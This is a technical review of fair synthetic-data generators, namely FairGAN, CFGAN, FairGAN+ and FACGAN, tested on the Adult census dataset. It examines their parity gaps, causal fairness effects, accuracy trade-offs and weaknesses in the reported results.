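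This also exposes a weakness in the case for FairGAN. The naive tables satisfy D2's condition perfectly, since generated men and women have the same distribution, yet they fail on real people. Defeating D2 therefore can't be enough. Xu and Zhang reply that FairGAN's generator starts from the real s, so columns independent of it are also independent of people's real sex. But a generated row doesn't describe a real person, so the s it starts with is as arbitrary as one attached afterwards. FairGAN helps only if it changes the combined rows in a useful way, which its objective doesn't directly reward.

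In the toy example, two identical groups with two humps each even score better on the objective than two identical groups with a single hump of the original width, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't reward generated values for being close to real ones. The single hump that Xu and Zhang observed probably resulted more from how the networks happened to train than from the objective. Whether FairGAN leads to fair classifiers has to be tested experimentally.

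### The generated Adult table

Xu and Zhang made five synthetic tables with each method, all the same size as Adult, and reported the mean and standard deviation. They measured fidelity as the Euclidean distance between the estimated row probabilities in the real and synthetic tables, once without the sex column and once with it.

| | Parity gap in the data | Distance without sex | Distance with sex |
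| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.1989 | – | – |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.1798 ± 0.0026 | 0.0231 | 0.0198 |
| NaïveFairGAN-I | 0.0025 ± 0.0007 | 0.0226 | 0.0227 |
| NaïveFairGAN-II | 0.0062 ± 0.0037 | 0.0227 | 0.0232 |
| FairGAN | 0.0411 ± 0.0295 | 0.0233 | 0.0208 |

Xu and Zhang probably dropped Adult's incomplete rows before measuring its gap of 0.1989, because *FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap and lists 45,222 rows after cleaning.

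FairGAN cut the gap by about four-fifths. The naive methods did better on this measure because a random sex column is unrelated to the other columns. When sex is included, FairGAN's table is closer to the real one than the naive methods' tables are, as expected, because its D1 checks each row against its sex.

These distances can't show that FairGAN's changes were harmless, though, because the measure is too insensitive. Giving people a random sex, which destroys every link between sex and the other columns, raised the distance only from 0.0198 to 0.0227. *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used the chi-squared distance instead and found that FairGAN's table was the furthest from the real data of all the tables it compared.

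### ε-fairness

To check for proxies, Xu and Zhang use the definition of ε-fairness from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014). A table is ε-fair if every classifier that predicts s from the other columns has a balanced error rate above ε. The best possible value of ε is 0.5.

Suppose a classifier guesses sex from the other columns with a balanced error rate of e. If a hiring rule picks everyone the classifier labels a man, the share of men hired exceeds the share of women hired by 1 − 2e. This difference is the rule's parity gap. Conversely, any rule with a parity gap of d can be used to guess sex with a balanced error rate of (1 − d)/2. In an ε-fair table, every such error rate is above ε, so no classifier that uses only the other columns can have a parity gap as large as 1 − 2ε.

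In the real Adult table the balanced error rate was 0.1538, so some rule has a parity gap of 0.69. In FairGAN's table the rate was 0.3862 ± 0.0036, which lowers the gap to 0.23. The proxies for sex are much weaker, but 0.23 is still larger than the gap in the original incomes. It is a worst case, because a classifier trained to predict income has no particular reason to use the rule that best separates men from women.

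Feldman and colleagues also calculated how high the balanced error rate must be to rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule. Let β be the share of women that a classifier selects. A classifier at the limit selects a share 1.25β of men, so its parity gap is β/4 and its balanced error rate is ½ − β/8. If β is 11%, the share of high earners among women in Adult, the threshold is 0.486. FairGAN's 0.386 is well below that, although Xu and Zhang describe the remaining disparate impact as small.

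Even that figure may overstate how hard it is to guess group membership from the data. The definition covers every possible classifier, but Xu and Zhang tried only a linear support vector machine, which adds up evidence column by column and misses combinations, such as an occupation that suggests a woman only at certain ages. A more flexible classifier might well have a lower error rate.

Other researchers have found similar problems with adversaries like D2. The generator only has to fool the network it trains against, and a different network may still find the attribute. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) repeated adversarial training on a synthetic example with 100 random seeds and found that it was unstable and rarely hid the attribute completely. In the experiments of *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a newly trained classifier with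 the same architecture as the adversary could still predict the attribute, which suggests that the training had hidden the information from the adversary without removing it.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same failure using only logistic regression. It describes the failure as especially likely when the adversary is small or the attribute correlates with the prediction target, as sex does with income in Adult. All three studies tested hidden codes rather than generated tables, but FairGAN relies on the same kind of adversarial training.

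Feldman and colleagues remove proxies by changing the columns directly. Their method takes each person's rank within their group and gives them the value at that rank in a common distribution. In their invented example, a man whose test score of 500 puts him at the 95th percentile of men and a woman whose 750 puts her at the 95th percentile of women both receive 625. The method doesn't change the recorded outcomes. Xu and Zhang left it out of their comparison because it handles only numerical columns, and they left out older methods that relabel or reweight rows because those don't remove proxies. Their experiments show that FairGAN beats an ordinary GAN and two versions of shuffling, but don't compare it with the alternatives of the time.

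### Classifiers trained on the table

Xu and Zhang trained three classifiers on each table without the sex column and tested them on real rows. They used a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine with curved decision boundaries, and a decision tree at most five levels deep.

| Trained on | Gap, linear | Gap, curved | Gap, tree | Accuracy, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.1784 | 0.1788 | 0.1547 | 0.8469 |
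| Ordinary GAN | 0.1712 | 0.1623 | 0.1640 | 0.8363 |
| NaïveFairGAN-I | 0.1580 | 0.1602 | 0.1506 | 0.8340 |
| NaïveFairGAN-II | 0.1579 | 0.1603 | 0.1588 | 0.8356 |
| FairGAN | 0.0461 ± 0.0424 | 0.0526 ± 0.0353 | 0.0754 ± 0.0641 | 0.8217 ± 0.0093 |

The naive tables fail as the toy example predicts. The tables' own parity gaps were close to zero, but classifiers trained on them had gaps of about 0.16 when tested on real data, barely below those of classifiers trained on real data. When Xu and Zhang tested the same classifiers on synthetic rows, the linear one trained on NaïveFairGAN-I's table had a gap of 0.0018, so testing only on synthetic data would have made it look almost perfectly fair.

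FairGAN reduced the linear classifier's gap by about three-quarters, so it changed the combined rows usefully even though its objective doesn't require this. The reduction is unreliable, however, because the standard deviation of 0.0424 is almost as large as the average gap. The decision tree's gap is larger and more variable still. An organisation would publish one table, not the average of five, and that table might leave a gap of 0.09 or more. In the later FairGAN+ paper, Xu and Zhang, from the same group, measured the gap again with logistic regression and found it to be 0.0901 ± 0.0220. *TabFairGAN* (2021) argues that training against a single critic is more stable than training against two or three discriminators.

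The linear classifier was 2.5 points less accurate when trained on FairGAN's data than when trained on real data. An ordinary GAN loses 1.1 points because it imitates the table imperfectly, which leaves about 1.5 points due to the fairness constraint. Always predicting low income is about 75% accurate, and training on FairGAN's data lost roughly a quarter of the gain over that baseline achieved with real data. The curved version of the classifier and the decision tree reached 81.8% and 80.4%.

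Xu and Zhang's conference version gives the accuracy on real data as 0.8649, not 0.8469. Two digits look transposed, since logistic regression on the same table reaches about 85%. If 0.8649 were correct, the loss would be 4.3 points.

Xu and Zhang also varied λ from 0 to 2. As λ grew, the parity gap fell sharply in the generated data and also fell in the linear classifier's predictions on real rows. The distance from the real table rose slightly and accuracy dropped slightly. They took this as a sign that fairness requires little loss of data quality or accuracy, but the distance barely changes even when the data change a lot, and the rough formula still predicts a data gap of 0.02 at λ = 2. The sweep therefore doesn't show how much accuracy FairGAN would lose at a gap closer to zero.

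## CFGAN (2019): constraints on causal effects

FairGAN's second discriminator penalizes any difference between generated men and generated women, whatever its cause. *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, which Xu, Wu and colleagues published a year later, calls this "causal blindness". It proposes CFGAN, which penalizes only the differences in income that sex causes. CFGAN can also narrow the constraint to effects that pass through chosen columns, such as marital status. Unlike FairGAN, it requires a causal graph of the table.

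### Interventions and paths

A causal graph has an arrow from each column to every column it directly influences, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A small graph for Adult could have three arrows: sex → marital status, sex → income and marital status → income. Suppose the people in such a table have these invented rates:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Married | 60% | 20% |
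| High income, if married | 45% | 35% |
| High income, if unmarried | 10% | 5% |

Overall, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes, much as in Adult. The parity gap is 0.20, but that alone doesn't show how much of it comes through marriage.

Causal definitions of fairness rely on Judea Pearl's do-operator, which describes an intervention. Writing do(s = 1) means setting everyone's sex to "man", deleting any arrows that point to sex in the causal graph, and letting the change affect the other columns. This differs from selecting the men already in the table. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with photographs of faces. Selecting the faces with a mustache gives only men, but do(mustache = 1) also puts mustaches on women, because growing one doesn't change a person's sex.

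The total effect of sex on income is

TE = P(y = 1 | do(s = 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(s = 0))

Constraining the total effect treats everything that sex causes as unfair, by whatever route. In the small graph, the total effect is 0.31 − 0.11 = 0.20, the same as the parity gap. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) point out in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that the two are always equal when nothing in the graph influences sex. Otherwise they can differ. If a survey reached men mainly in a rich city and women mainly in a poor one, the table would have a parity gap even if sex had no effect on anyone's pay. Demographic parity would count that gap as unfair, although the total effect would be zero.

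A path-specific effect covers only some of the routes from sex to income. To isolate the route through marital status, we change a woman's sex to "man" where it influences marriage but leave it as "woman" where it influences income directly. Women with the men's marriage rate would have high incomes 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 23% of the time, so the indirect effect is 0.23 − 0.11 = 0.12. With the women's marriage rate and the men's income rates, the figure is 17%, so the direct effect is 0.06. The two effects add up to 0.18, less than the total effect of 0.20, because marriage raises men's chance of a high income by more than women's.

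The analyst decides which paths are unfair. In a loan example, Zhang and colleagues treat race → postcode → loan as discrimination but race → income → loan as explainable, since a lender may reasonably refuse someone with a low income. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) treats each such definition of unfairness as a set of arrows to delete.

Demographic parity can't distinguish a direct effect of sex from an effect through other variables. Women fare worse in both Adult and a Dutch census table, but through different paths. In Adult, Zhang and colleagues measured an effect of 0.175 through paths containing marital status and 0.025 along the direct path from sex to income. In the Dutch table, with occupation as the outcome, the direct effect was 0.220 and the effect through marital status was 0.001.

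The counterfactual effect compares the same two interventions for people with a particular recorded profile, such as women of a given age and education. It comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group.

### One small network per column

An ordinary generator uses one network to produce all the columns. CausalGAN gives each column its own sub-network and connects the sub-networks according to the causal graph. In the small example, the sub-network for sex receives only random noise. The sub-network for marital status receives its own noise and the value of sex, and the one for income receives noise, sex and marital status. The noise represents everything about a person that the table leaves out.

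With this wiring, replacing the output for sex by a constant simulates an intervention. Kocaoglu and colleagues show that two models with the same graph and the same distribution of rows give the same result for every intervention. So if the graph is right and the generated rows match the real ones in distribution, the simulated interventions are right. This assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two columns at once. CFGAN's version also requires every possible row to have nonzero probability, a condition barely met by a table with very few rows that list a woman as a husband.

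CFGAN uses two generators. G1 is a CausalGAN, and its rows form the table that gets published. G2 has the same sub-networks, weights and noise, but its value for sex is fixed. For each draw of noise, G2 runs once with s = 1 and once with s = 0, which gives the income of one imaginary person as a man and as a woman. D1 compares G1's rows with real rows, and D2 tries to tell G2's two sets of incomes apart. The objective is FairGAN's with a new fairness term in place of V2:

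J2 = E[log D2(y under do(s = 1))] + E[log(1 − D2(y under do(s = 0)))]

Training G2 to fool D2 changes the weights G2 shares with G1, which makes the published table fairer. FairGAN's D2 takes every column except sex as input, but CFGAN's takes only income. The table can therefore still record husbands as men, as long as incomes come out equal for the two sexes.

For indirect discrimination, G2 uses two values of sex. The sub-networks on the unfair paths receive 1 or 0, as before, and all the others always receive 0. In the small graph, marital status changes with the intervention, while the income sub-network receives the resulting marital status and s = 0. D2 then has to distinguish between high-income rates of 23% and 11%. For direct discrimination, income responds to the changed sex and marital status doesn't.

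For counterfactual fairness, CFGAN uses the same connections as for the total effect but filters the noise. It first runs G1 and keeps only the noise draws whose rows fit the chosen profile, then runs G2 on those draws alone.

D2 compares the two sets of incomes as groups and doesn't check whether each person's two incomes match. Suppose a coin toss decided each person's income, with heads giving a high income only to men and tails only to women. Half of each group would have high incomes, so D2 would find no difference between the groups, even though changing any person's sex would change their income.

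Researchers disagree about this difference between groups and individuals. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replies that for any predictor with parity there is a causal model, such as the coin toss, that fits the data and in which the predictor treats individuals unfairly.

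Conversely, counterfactual fairness implies parity in some simple cases. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a causal graph of sex, department and admission with no unrecorded common causes.

### The simplified Adult table

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested CFGAN only on Adult, using a much simpler version of the dataset than the one used to test FairGAN. Following Zhang and colleagues, they kept 11 columns and reduced each to two values, so only 2,048 different rows are possible. They did this because the algorithm that finds the causal graph slows down sharply as the number of columns and values grows.

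The CFGAN paper also reports 65,123 rows, which equals Adult's 48,842 rows plus a second copy of its 16,281 test rows. The parity gap in that enlarged table, calculated from the repository's counts, is 0.1936, exactly the total effect the paper reports for the real data. The duplication probably does little harm, since most rows in such a simple table already match many others.

They measured fidelity by the χ² distance, which compares how often each possible row occurs in the two tables and is zero when the frequencies agree. The accuracy here is that of a support vector machine trained on each table:

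| | Total effect | Indirect effect | χ² distance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.1936 | 0.1754 | 0 | 81.8% |
| CausalGAN | 0.1721 | 0.1508 | 14,482 | 81.4% |
| FairGAN | 0.0021 | 0.0133 | 41,931 | 80.9% |
| PSE-DR | – | 0.0243 | 12,468 | 80.7% |
| CFGAN, total effect | 0.0102 | – | 14,566 | 81.3% |
| CFGAN, indirect effect | – | 0.0030 | 19,724 | 80.4% |

In the CFGAN experiments, an effect counts as fair if it lies between −0.05 and 0.05, a limit that Zhang and colleagues trace to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. The effects for both versions of CFGAN are well within this range.

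In the total-effect comparison, CFGAN's table is much closer to the real one than FairGAN's. Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest that FairGAN removes too much information because it ignores causes. But the total effect and the parity gap are the same number here, so both models were trained for the same kind of fairness in the income column. A simpler explanation is that FairGAN's D2 also penalizes differences in every other column. The paper doesn't test this with a FairGAN whose D2 receives only income.

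CFGAN's distance is almost the same as that of CausalGAN, which has no fairness constraint. Most of the distance therefore comes from imperfect imitation, and the fairness constraint adds too little to see next to it. The remaining effect of 0.0102 is lower than the objective's optimum, which the rough calculation for FairGAN puts at about 0.038 when λ = 1 and D2 takes only income as input. The gap may be partly due to chance in training. The paper gives no standard deviations.

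### A rival without neural networks

The older method, PSE-DR, kept better fidelity than CFGAN on indirect discrimination. Zhang and colleagues designed it to change as little of the table as possible. It learns the causal graph, estimates the probability of high income for each combination of the columns that point to income, and adjusts only those probabilities. An optimizer finds the adjustment that changes the distribution of rows least while keeping the direct and indirect effects within 0.05. The method then samples a new table.

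PSE-DR's table was closer to the real data than even CausalGAN's, and a support vector machine trained on it was slightly more accurate than one trained on CFGAN's. CFGAN left a smaller indirect effect, but both methods were within the limit. Neural networks should help most with many columns or with continuous values, which the experiment had removed.

The accuracies leave little room for comparison, because the real data give an accuracy less than six points above that of always predicting "low". CFGAN lost 0.4 points of that gain with the total-effect constraint and 1.4 with the indirect-effect constraint.

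Xu, Wu and colleagues don't report whether the trained classifiers were fair. Zhang and colleagues had done so for PSE-DR, and their results show that a classifier's predictions can be much less fair than its training data. With the column-rewriting method of Feldman and colleagues, the indirect effect was 0.050 in the training data but 0.167 in the predictions. With PSE-DR, it was 0.049 in the training data and 0.041 in the predictions of a support vector machine.

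### A separate model for each criterion

The dashes in the table mark figures that the paper lists as not available. Each criterion needed its own trained CFGAN, and nobody measured the total effect in the model trained for indirect discrimination, or the indirect effect in the model trained for total effect. The missing figures matter because one effect can be zero while another is large. In the small example, suppose a generator lowers the chance of a high income to 15% for married men and 5% for unmarried men, and leaves the women's rates alone. Then 11% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so the total effect is zero. The indirect effect is still 0.12, since it depends only on the marriage rates and the women's income rates. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) describes earlier fair generators as often failing to meet several constraints at once.

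*Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) keeps CFGAN's pair of graph-shaped networks but uses them to weight real rows instead of generating new ones. Its comparison on Adult reports only one total effect, 0.0106, and one indirect effect, 0.0034, for CFGAN's two models.

Their reweighted Adult table had a Wasserstein distance of about 0.7 from the original, compared with 1.8 for CFGAN and 5.2 for FairGAN. This advantage is plausible for a method that only reuses real people's records. Some of the baseline numbers, including all four accuracies on real data, are identical to the 2019 ones, so the comparison isn't an independent check on those earlier figures.

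Zhao and colleagues added a second dataset, COMPAS, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute and reoffending within two years as the outcome. CFGAN cut the total effect on COMPAS from 0.2389 to 0.0364, with a standard deviation of 0.0175. This result is less convincing than the one on Adult, because a value one standard deviation higher would exceed the limit of 0.05.

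### Counterfactual fairness in four subgroups

For counterfactual fairness, the profile consisted of race and native country, each with two values, which makes four subgroups. The numbers are the counterfactual effects of sex on income in each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data | 0.2023 | 0.1293 | 0.1266 | 0.1785 | 81.8% |
| CausalGAN | 0.1824 | 0.1155 | 0.1466 | 0.0959 | 81.4% |
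| A1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 76.2% |
| A3 | 0.2159 | 0.1127 | 0.1056 | 0.1860 | 81.6% |
| CFGAN | 0.0209 | 0.0034 | −0.0030 | −0.0482 | 81.3% |

Kusner and colleagues proposed A1 and A3. A1 predicts income using only columns that sex doesn't influence. Its accuracy equals the share of low earners in the table, so it almost certainly labelled everyone a low earner. A3 estimates each person's hidden factors by assuming that they simply add to the effects of the recorded columns. It left the effects of sex about as large as before.

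CFGAN met the limit in all four subgroups, but its result was within 0.002 of the limit in the fourth, where the effect changed sign and men became less likely than women to have high incomes. CausalGAN, which was trained only to match the data, missed the real effect in that subgroup by 0.08. With errors of that size, CFGAN's result could easily have fallen outside the limit.

The choice of profile made the counterfactual test easier than its name suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, nothing influences sex, and sex doesn't influence race or native country, so the counterfactual effect equals the ordinary parity gap within each subgroup. The test therefore measured demographic parity in four subgroups, which is stricter than overall parity but falls far short of a guarantee to each individual.

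Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, prove that the counterfactual effect is unidentifiable if the profile includes a column through which sex influences income. This means that the table and the graph can't determine the effect.

Marital status is such a column in the small graph. Among married women, 35% have high incomes. If these women had been men, some might have stayed single, and we can't tell from the table how many. If all of them had married, 45% would have high incomes, and if none had, 10% would. The counterfactual effect could be anything from −0.25 to +0.10, so even its direction is unknown.

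If an effect isn't identifiable, CFGAN's filtered noise would still produce a single number for it, but that number would depend on how the networks used the noise. D1 couldn't correct it, because many different ways of using the noise give the same rows. Xu, Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all the effects are identifiable, which is true of race and native country.

Wu, Zhang and Wu instead calculate upper and lower bounds. They used seven Adult columns, with age, education, marital status and type of employer as the profile. For one profile, the bounds on the effect in an ordinary logistic regression were 0 and 0.523. They then adjusted the classifier until the bounds lay within 0.05, and its test accuracy fell from 77.2% to 69.5%. Always predicting "low" would have been fairer and more accurate, so their adjustment is a poor guide to how much accuracy must be lost to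 achieve individual fairness.

Some path-specific effects are unidentifiable too. Suppose sex → marital status → hours worked → income counts as unfair, but sex → marital status → income doesn't. Marital status would then have to change with sex along one path and stay the same along the other, and the data can't show how a person's marital status under one sex relates to their marital status under the other. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues cut arrows into income until the conflict disappears, which removes more than the unfair effect.

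### Where the graph comes from

CFGAN needs a causal graph as input. The graph for the Adult dataset came from the PC algorithm, which tests whether columns are independent when others are held fixed. These tests often can't determine an arrow's direction, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the columns into three tiers and allowed no arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. The first tier held sex, age, race and native country, the second held education and marital status, and the third held everything else, including income.

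That ordering rules out an arrow from income to marital status, though high earners may well be more likely to marry. If the arrow did run that way, sex couldn't affect income through marriage, and a CFGAN trained against indirect discrimination would be removing an effect that doesn't exist. Its rows could still match the real table just as well. Kocaoglu and colleagues warn that a generator with a wrong graph can fit the data and still be wrong about interventions.

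Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three causal discovery algorithms on the same Adult columns and got three different graphs. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, including ones through marital status and weekly hours. GES found far fewer arrows and no path from race to income. FCI, which allows for unrecorded common causes, connected only one protected attribute, marital status, to income by a fully directed path. CFGAN needs a direction for every arrow, so it couldn't use FCI's graph without further assumptions.

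The estimated effect depends heavily on the causal graph. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, estimated the combined total effect of sex, age and race on income in Adult with five different graphs. The effect was 0.386 with the PC graph, 0.214 with the GES graph, and between 0.0001 and 0.389 with three graphs that a language model helped to build.

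Partial knowledge of the causal graph may be enough for some purposes. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) reports simulations with 10 columns and 20 arrows in which the GES algorithm learned the graph from the data. Average unfairness was 0.264 for a predictor that used every column and 0.084 for one designed to work with an incomplete graph, though both varied widely between runs. The simulations had no hidden common causes or selection effects of the kind real tables have.

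Adult has at least one obvious selection effect. It lists 19,716 husbands and only 2,331 wives. Nearly every husband in 1994 had a wife, so being male can't have made people that much more likely to be married. The difference must come mainly from which spouses were included in the table. None of the 11 columns records this selection, so in the causal graph the difference appears as an effect of sex on marital status. The largest unfair path in CFGAN's experiment begins with the arrow between those two variables.

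## FairGAN+ (2019): training a fair classifier with the generator

FairGAN and CFGAN generate a table and leave users to train their own classifier. A year after FairGAN, Xu and Zhang wrote that training on fair data doesn't guarantee a fair classifier, and that some kinds of fairness can't be achieved through the data at all. FairGAN+ therefore trains a classifier together with the generator, so users get both a synthetic table and a classifier.

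### What a fair table can't guarantee

Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same error rates for each group, so whether it holds depends on the classifier as well as the table. For example, a classifier that labels everyone a low earner has the same error rates for men and women, but a logistic regression trained on the same table might identify a larger share of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women.

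Demographic parity looked more promising, but a logistic regression trained on FairGAN's data had a parity gap of 0.0901 on real people, nearly twice the 0.0461 that Xu and Zhang had reported for a linear support vector machine. The two papers' other figures for FairGAN's tables are identical, so the researchers apparently used the same five tables in both. Both classifiers are linear, but only the support vector machine met the researchers' limit of 0.05.

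The gap in true positive rates was larger for the classifier trained on FairGAN's data (0.1473) than for the same type of classifier trained on real data (0.1017). Xu and Zhang don't say which sex does worse. They define the gap as the men's rate minus the women's, but the figures contradict one another if read that way, so at least some must be absolute values.

The original gap, which favoured men, probably reversed and grew, according to a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. Only two sets of error rates fit the parity gap, the two error-rate gaps, the accuracy of 82.6% and the shares of high earners in Adult. In one, the classifier finds about 59% of high-earning women and 45% of high-earning men. The other, in which it finds fewer of the women, is much less plausible because the classifier would be less accurate on women than one that always answers "low". FairGAN's table has more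 high-earning women and fewer high-earning men than the real one, so a classifier trained on it should predict "high" more often for women and less often for men.

### Five networks

FairGAN+ borrows its classifier from ACGAN, an earlier image model that gives the generator a label and trains a classifier to predict that label from the generated image. FairGAN's generator received a person's sex and generated the income label itself. FairGAN+ instead draws sex s and income y separately, each in its overall proportion, and the generator produces only the remaining columns x. About a quarter of both men and women are therefore high earners before training begins.

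The first discriminator, D1, compares real and generated rows, and D2 guesses the sex in generated rows from x and y, as in FairGAN. The classifier η is a logistic regression that reads x, without s, and outputs the probability of a high income. The third discriminator, D3, sees that probability and guesses the person's sex. The three discriminators try to raise

V = V1 + λ · V2 + μ · V3

V3 = E[log D3(η(x)) for men] + E[log(1 − D3(η(x))) for women]

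while the generator and the classifier try to lower it. V1 and V2 are FairGAN's terms, adapted to the separate draws of s and y. The weight μ does for the classifier what λ does for the table. A further term rewards η for predicting the correct label on both real and generated rows, and the generator also trains to increase it. The printed formula for this term counts only high earners, presumably as shorthand, because a classifier trained on it alone could score perfectly by always answering "high".

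If D3 can do no better than chance, η's scores have the same distribution for men and women, and demographic parity holds at any cut-off.

For equalized odds, D3 also receives the true label, so the score helps it predict sex only if the score contains information about sex that the label doesn't. When the score doesn't help, high-earning men and women have the same score distribution, and so do low-earning men and women. For equal opportunity, D3 trains only on high earners.

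### Results on Adult

Xu and Zhang trained each model five times with λ = μ = 1 and evaluated the classifiers on real rows. They compared FairGAN+ with ACGAN, which has no fairness constraint, and with adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against an adversary without generating data.

| Classifier | Parity gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
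| Trained on real data | 0.1834 | 0.1017 | 0.0746 | 84.5% |
| ACGAN | 0.1119 ± 0.0182 | 0.0854 ± 0.0316 | 0.0395 ± 0.0098 | 83.6% |
| Trained on FairGAN's data | 0.0901 ± 0.0220 | 0.1473 ± 0.0608 | 0.0361 ± 0.0145 | 82.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.0760 ± 0.0058 | 0.0388 ± 0.0234 | 0.0184 ± 0.0121 | 79.0% |
| FairGAN+, demographic parity | 0.0141 ± 0.0065 | – | – | 81.8% |
| FairGAN+, equalized odds | – | 0.0312 ± 0.0316 | 0.0245 ± 0.0124 | 82.2% |

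The parity version nearly eliminated the gap it was trained to reduce. It lost 2.7 points of accuracy, almost a third of the gain that logistic regression on real data makes over always predicting "low". The equalized-odds version lost 2.3 points. Its average gaps are within the 0.05 limit, but the standard deviation of the true positive gap is as large as its average, so some runs may well have exceeded the limit. Xu and Zhang nevertheless call the classifier's fairness "guaranteed".

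The dashes mark figures listed as not available, because each version was scored only on the fairness notion it was trained for. The missing figures are probably poor, since a classifier as accurate as the parity version, with so small a parity gap, can't also have equal error rates when the base rates differ this much.

ACGAN's classifier has a parity gap well below that of the classifier trained on real data, even though none of ACGAN's networks enforces fairness. ACGAN draws sex and income separately and generates additional high-earning women, with values typical of such women in the other columns, so its classifier learns to associate those values with high incomes more often. Xu and Zhang liken the separate draws to shuffling the sex column, but shuffling barely helped in FairGAN's experiments. FairGAN's gap of 0.0901 is only about one standard deviation below ACGAN's, which suggests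 that its second discriminator added little on this measure.

The separate draws also explain the small parity gaps in the generated tables, which were 0.0106 and 0.0116 for the two versions of FairGAN+ and 0.0120 for ACGAN. D2 weakened the proxies for sex. The balanced error rate for guessing sex was 0.1964 in ACGAN's table and 0.3867 in the parity version's table, almost the same as FairGAN's 0.3862. It was 0.3207 in the equalized-odds version's table, so sex was easier to guess there than in the parity version's table.

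Xu and Zhang argue that training the networks together improves both the generated table and the classifier. They say FairGAN+'s data is closer to the real data than FairGAN's, but it is closer on only one of four distance measures, by 0.0001, and farther on the other three. They also did not train a version of FairGAN+ without its generator, which would show whether the generated rows help the classifier.

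### Adversarial debiasing

The comparison with adversarial debiasing comes closest to such a test, and FairGAN+ appears to win it by about three points of accuracy. The method's inventors got much better results. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a logistic regression on Adult while an adversary tried to guess sex from its output and the true label. They adjusted the classifier's weights in the direction opposite to

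∇P − proj(∇P) − α · ∇A

where ∇P is the gradient of the classifier's loss and ∇A is the gradient of the adversary's loss. The first term improves the predictions. The second, the projection of ∇P onto ∇A, removes any part of that improvement that would also help the adversary, and the third works directly against the adversary.

Their classifier's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and its true positive and false positive gaps were about 0.011 and 0.005. Both the loss of accuracy and the gaps were smaller than FairGAN+'s. The two studies prepared the columns differently, so the absolute accuracies aren't directly comparable, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points in Xu and Zhang's rerun, compared with 1.5 in the original.

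Tuning may explain much of the difference. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell describe their method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first models were closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they got better results by increasing α during training. Xu and Zhang don't describe how they tuned the method, so their table is weak evidence that adding a generator produces a better classifier.

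The original paper also gives counts for the 16,281 test rows, which show how the classifier reached equalized odds:

| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-earning women found (of 590) | 325 | 327 |
| High-earning men found (of 3,256) | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| Low-earning women labelled high (of 4,831) | 120 | 313 |
| Low-earning men labelled high (of 7,604) | 697 | 533 |

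After debiasing, the classifier identified only two more of the high-earning women. It equalized the true positive rates by missing 222 more high-earning men, and the false positive rates mainly by wrongly labelling 193 more women as high earners. The parity gap calculated from the counts fell from 0.172 to 0.100, so a classifier can come close to equalized odds and still select men far more often than women.

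### The classifier and the table are separate products

D3 constrains only η, so it gives no direct protection when someone trains a different model on FairGAN+'s table. Xu and Zhang don't report how such a model would perform. The parity version's table hides sex about as well as FairGAN's, so a logistic regression trained on it might well have a gap closer to FairGAN's 0.09 than to η's 0.014.

This limits the uses of FairGAN+. An organisation that wants one fair classifier for one decision can use η or train a fair classifier directly on the real data, but one that wants to publish a table for unknown users still depends on the assumption that Xu and Zhang set out to replace. They point out that generated rows can help a classifier when real data are scarce, but Adult has tens of thousands of rows, so it doesn't test that case.

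### FACGAN

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Minimizing Generative Adversarial Network for Fair Generation and Classification*, kept the joint training and merged D2 and D3 into a single adversary. Their model, FACGAN, has a generator, a discriminator, a classifier and an adversary that guesses sex from both the generated rows and the classifier's predictions. They aim to minimise the mutual information between sex and the rows, and between sex and the predictions, and they treat the adversary's failure to guess sex as a sign of success.

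The other change, meant to recover accuracy, gives the generator some columns from real rows in addition to noise. Chen and colleagues chose these columns with the F-statistic, which compares how much a column varies between groups with how much it varies within them. For Adult, they kept the eight columns most strongly related to income, then dropped "relationship" and weekly hours, the two most strongly related to sex. That left two education columns, age, marital status, capital gains and capital losses.

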